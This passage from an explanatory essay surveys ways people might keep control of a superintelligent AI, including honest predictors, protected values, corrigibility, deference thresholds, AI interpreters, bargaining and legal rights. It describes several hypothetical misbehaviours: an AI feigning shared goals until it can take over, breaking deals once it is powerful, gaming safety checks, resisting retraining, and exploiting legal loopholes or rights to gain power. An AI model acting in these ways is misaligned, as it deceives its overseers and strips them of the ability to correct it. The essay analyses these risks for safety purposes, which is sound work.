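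The difficulty is building an AI that predicts well without acquiring goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose two safeguards in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. First, the training data would separate what somebody said from what is true. For example, *AI Safety* (2026) explains that if a company says its product is safe, the system would record only that the company said so. Second, training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so the system would earn no reward by forecasting a bank failure that happens only because people believe the forecast.

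Bengio and his co-authors also prove a bound, under certain assumptions:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

To find R, we group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. They do not provide a finished design in which anyone could measure either number. They also admit that a system might have beliefs it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal.

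The fourth memoir is too pessimistic in one respect. An ant that cannot understand infection might still understand the answer to "Will most of us survive if we move across the river?" Likewise, people could ask the AI how likely a land tax is to increase poverty, and use the answer without following the reasons. But they can ask only about harms they have thought of. Conitzer also suspects that some people would eventually give in and let the AI act directly, since it could then do far more for them.

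### Protected values and inferred wishes

The humans in the sixth memoir may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred, above all the Ant Hill. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and the ageing sun. The ants are safe, but they can never settle on other planets, even if they wanted to, because this would require slightly different ant hills.

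Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also contains a few "hard constraints". Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that obeying the law is not among them, and quotes Amodei saying that every AI's constitution might have to begin with a section that takes precedence. Such constraints work best when they forbid something definite, such as helping to make a biological weapon. It is much harder to use them to protect something as vague as human dignity.

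Even precisely defined terms can be hard for an AI to apply. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a system whose goal is to produce diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the system describes the world in terms of quantum physics, it has to work out what in that description counts as an atom. A superintelligence might also find that some things people value correspond to nothing in its understanding of the world. Conitzer gives the example of people who care about what happens to ghosts.

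In the seventh memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. After much controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council's task resembles proposals for an AI that is unsure what people want and learns from their behaviour. Such an AI has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that they dislike its plans.

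Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from other ants that its wishes might reveal little about theirs. The council could maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would be applying its own idea of what is good for ants. If there are objective moral facts, a superintelligence may be better than people at discovering them, but people might not like the result. Conitzer asks whether they would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that were the right thing to do.

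### How large the gap might be

Conitzer doesn't think that research on these proposals is worthless. He suggests that many researchers really have a different kind of AI in mind, and lists five possibilities:

1. The AI is more intelligent than people in every field, but not by much, so people could still follow its decisions with a lot of effort and help.
2. It is vastly superior in some abilities, such as speed or engineering, but not in all of them.
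3. It only imitates people, perhaps with little real understanding, but does so well enough to be dangerous.
4. It is not superintelligent itself but can build a system that is.
5. It is vastly more intelligent than people but does not know what it is like to be human, so it still needs information from them.

Conitzer sees little reason to believe the first possibility, which is closest to Deutsch's view. Humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence, and he takes people's lasting difficulty with quantum physics as a sign that some things may be beyond them. He finds the second possibility more realistic. It also fits the evidence so far, since AI has gone well beyond human experts in parts of mathematics but not in forecasting.

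The size of the gap matters because the ants in the memoirs can learn almost nothing from an explanation, whereas people can learn a great deal. Each new concept lets people recognise more actions and ask more questions. If a superintelligence's advantage is mainly speed, restricting it to plans that people understand would slow them down, but would not necessarily rule out the best plans permanently. Conitzer acknowledges that people might also decide that safety is worth the loss of some opportunities.

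### Approving goals instead of actions

People who can't judge a system's individual actions might approve its goals and design instead. An AI that builds a more intelligent successor has the same problem, because by Vinge's principle it can't predict everything the successor will do. It has to reason more abstractly, for example by showing that the successor will take an action only after proving that the action serves the goal. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

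The first AI can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons in the same way. By Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove that a particular statement is true if it has a proof in that system, it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove that all its proofs are sound could therefore prove anything, including that 1 = 2. The AI can safely trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before. Researchers have found partial solutions for simplified cases.

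People don't need absolute proof to trust something, so this obstacle may matter less to them. But they still have the more basic problem of finding out which goal a large neural network has learned. Even a proof about the goal might not help. The humans who farmed anteaters were pursuing exactly the goal they had received, so proving that they would pursue it would have reassured the ants without changing the outcome.

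For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that the systems treat their own goals as possibly mistaken and do not resist correction. Nobody has found a satisfactory formal definition of this property. People would also have to notice a mistake before they could correct it, and they might not notice one in a decision they don't understand.

### Deferring to the system

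People often rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning they cannot follow, and they could rely on a superintelligence in the same way. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) discuss four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. One is that credible AI advisers say the system is safe. Clymer and colleagues consider this argument relevant only if AI becomes much more powerful.

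The main argument for deference is the system's track record. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 70% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 89% of the time, so the person would do best to accept its answer every time.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, nevertheless argues that people should treat an AI's answer as strong evidence rather than as a replacement for their own reasons. They should normally defer to a reliable AI, but reconsider in four cases:

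- The question is outside the field in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The person knows something that the AI has probably not considered.

These are sensible rules for a medical AI that reads X-rays. With a superintelligence, though, people would seldom know anything relevant that it had missed, and only another AI could be comparably reliable. The most important decisions would often fall outside any tested field because they were new, so under the first rule people would have to reconsider in the cases where they most wanted help.

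Deference also requires some understanding. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to summarise articles. This is reasonable if the researcher knows that the AI doesn't check whether the articles are true. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they would have to learn more, give good grounds for trusting somebody who does understand, or decline to decide.

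Even thousands of good decisions are weak evidence of how a system will act later if it has a reason to behave well for the time being. Bengio and his co-authors warned in 2025 that an AI with harmful goals might pretend to share people's goals until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

### An illustration: how reliable the system would have to be

These invented numbers illustrate when deferring to the system is worthwhile. Suppose a good plan is worth 1 and a bad plan is worth −1,000. People accept the 20% of the system's plans that they understand, all of which are good, and reject the rest. A rejected plan is worth 0, so this policy is worth 0.2 per plan on average.

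If people accept every plan instead, and a share q of all plans is good, the average value is q − 1,000(1 − q). This is better than 0.2 when

q − 1,000(1 − q) > 0.2
1,001q > 1,000.2
q > 0.9992.

Deferring to every plan is therefore better only if more than 99.92% of plans are good, which means that fewer than one in 1,251 is bad. In general, if a bad plan costs L and people understand a share s of the plans, the threshold is

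q > (L + s) / (L + 1).

| Cost of a bad plan | Share understood | Share of plans that must be good |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 92.73% |
| 100 | 20% | 99.21% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 99.92% |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 99.99992% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 99.90% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.99% |

The threshold rises as people understand more plans, because they have less to gain from deferring. But the standard for the plans they don't understand stays the same. If a bad plan causes a loss of 1,000, deferring is worthwhile only if fewer than one in 1,001 of those plans are bad.

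Showing that a system meets this standard would take a long time. If one plan in 1,001 were bad, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing about 3,000 good plans in a row, which would take 58 years at one plan a week. People would also have to carry out plans they didn't understand to collect the evidence, and a bad land tax might look good for decades.

Deference is easier to justify when a separate check screens the AI's plans or when doing nothing is harmful. If the check catches 90% of bad plans and passes all the good ones, people can accept the plans that pass as long as fewer than one in 101 of all the plans they don't understand is bad. If each rejection does 10 units of harm, as it might during an epidemic, people can tolerate up to 1.1% bad plans among those they don't understand, even without the check. The dying ants would therefore have had good reason to accept an antifungal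 from humans who were right 99% of the time.

None of this applies if a bad plan would cause human extinction and people regard that as infinitely bad, because no success rate below 100% would then be high enough. But refusing every plan might also carry some risk of extinction, and people would then have to compare the two risks.

### Weaker AIs as interpreters

People might trust a weaker AI to study a superintelligence's plans and explain them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses going further by handing nearly all safety research and strategic decisions to AIs only just capable enough for the work. People would keep control of long-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

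Humans could hand over the work of aligning more capable AIs, and the decision whether to build them, to AIs that think no better than the best human experts but might work more than 30 times faster. These AIs would be easier to oversee than a superintelligence and less likely to be plotting against people. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that, with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, they would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks. It also says that a rushed handover would be extremely risky and that more time would be much better.

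The estimate depends heavily on the good start, which requires the first AIs to be honest and wise even on work that nobody can check. People would have to establish that the AIs have these qualities without checking that work.

Conitzer also argues that an AI that is not itself superintelligent would probably be "similarly in the dark" about how things look to one that is. A chain of AI interpreters, each a little more capable than the last, might help. It could save people years of study, but the final explanation would still have to use concepts that the human mind can form.

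### Enhancing human minds

Conitzer excludes brain implants and other changes to human minds from his argument, so enhancement might get around it, just as an ant with a human brain could understand the fungus. Enhancement could come from the brain hardware that Deutsch expects, or from emulated minds, which are simulations of human brains on computers. Redwood Research mentions emulated minds as an alternative to relying on AI. An emulated mind could run faster than a brain, and its copies could divide up the study of a superintelligence's decisions.

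The main difficulty is time. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain or use an implant to add new concepts to one, and Redwood Research expects this alternative to be harder to achieve than safely deferring to AI. A superintelligence that arrived first might improve itself faster than surgeons could test an implant.

Enhancement could also change what people want. Someone made far more intelligent might come to regard ordinary human concerns much as people regard those of ants. People who were not enhanced would have to defer to those who were, instead of to an AI. That might be safer, because the enhanced people would have started with human values, but nobody knows how well those values would survive.

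### Bargaining

People might also trade with a superintelligence, for example by offering computing power or freedom from interference in return for its help. Bengio and colleagues think a deal is possible while an AI needs people and is too weak to overpower them. They expect any deal to last only until the AI can take over, because agreements usually depend on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but native species have no such power over an invasive species that displaces them.

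Suppose the winner of a conflict between people and an AI would get everything. An AI that cares only about its expected share of resources will prefer peace if a deal gives it a larger share than its probability of winning. People could therefore keep just under half if the AI had a 50% chance of winning, but just under 1% if it had a 99% chance. Even 1% might be worth having, because if the AI made the economy a thousand times larger, 1% of it would be ten times what people have today. But the AI would have to keep the deal after its chance of winning rose above 99%.

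To make a deal with a superintelligence, people would also have to understand what they were agreeing to. They might not recognise a dangerous clause, just as an ant could not tell whether a clause about anteater farms was harmless. Park doubts that people could meet a superintelligence as intellectual equals or use mathematics to "negotiate obedience".

### Shared legal institutions

Laws could make bargains more durable by giving many people and AI systems a common interest in enforcing them. Kolt describes a proposal to give AI systems legal rights and duties so they can make contracts and profit from peaceful trade with people. Societies already use law to govern companies and governments, which are far more powerful than any individual, though Kolt calls law's record mixed.

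Kolt distinguishes two reasons to obey the law, fear of punishment and a sense of duty. The threat of fines or deactivation may not deter an AI that people can't switch off. An AI with a sense of duty might respect the law's purpose as well as its wording, but researchers don't know how to instil that sense reliably. Without it, an AI told to make as much money as it legally can might find loopholes that people never notice because they can't understand them.

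The greatest danger is that AI systems would also write and interpret the law. AI judges that reason in a language only AI can read might issue rulings no human can follow, and AI legislators might set standards of care no person could meet. Giving AI systems legal rights could also backfire, as Kolt warns, because they could use those rights to gain power and then change the rules, much as some corporations have done. To avoid this, people could require that a law has no force until human legislators understand it. But the law could then cover only what they understand, leaving the superintelligence's least familiar actions unregulated.

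### The options compared

Most of these later options are meant for a world with superintelligence, but people would have to prepare them in advance. For example, an AI's training largely determines whether it answers honestly or accepts correction, and people may be unable to retrain a superintelligence against its will. The table begins with the options for the period before superintelligence.

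| Option | What people must understand | When it is available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Where advanced chips are and which research is dangerous | Before superintelligence, if the major powers agree | Secret projects continue, or no agreement is reached |
| Slower development | How to use the extra time to test each new model | Now | Rivals keep going, or the delay is too short |
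| Cap on capability | Which measurable level comes before the danger | Now, if companies or governments agree | The measure misses dangerous abilities |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Which projects are close to superintelligence | Now, but only to states | Nobody notices the project, or the attack starts a war |
| Narrow systems only | Which combinations of abilities are dangerous | Now | Developers combine the systems or build general ones for profit |
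| Resilience | Which services society cannot do without | Now and later | The opponent adapts, or the first defeat is permanent |
| Checking decisions, for example by proof or debate | Why the check works and what it assumes | Now, and later for decisions that people can still test | There is no quick test, or the system games it |
| Only recognisable actions | What each action is likely to lead to | Developers must build it in during training | It rules out the best plans, or familiar actions have unfamiliar effects |
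| Question-answering AI | The questions and answers, but not all the reasoning | After more research, and before people rely on AI agents | Nobody asks about the real danger, or people let the system act |
| Protected values | What they never want to change | Simple versions now | The values don't fit the system's concepts, or prevent welcome changes |
| Inferring what people would want | How the AI interprets their wishes | After more research | The question may have no answer |
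| Approving goals without predicting actions | The goal, and why the design will pursue it | Not yet possible for large neural networks | The goal is wrong, or the system has learned a different one |
| Deference | Where the system is reliable and how costly its errors are | Now in well-tested fields | A rare disaster outweighs many good decisions |
| Weaker AIs as interpreters | Why the interpreters are trustworthy | Once such AIs are capable enough, and before superintelligence | The interpreters do not understand the stronger system either |
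| Enhancement | How to improve a mind without damaging its values | Not yet | It comes too late, or changes what people want |
| Bargaining | Their own interests and the terms of the deal | While the AI still needs people | The AI becomes strong enough to break the deal |
| Shared legal institutions | The laws and their likely effects | Now, and later while people can still enforce the law | AI systems write laws that people cannot follow, or ignore the law |
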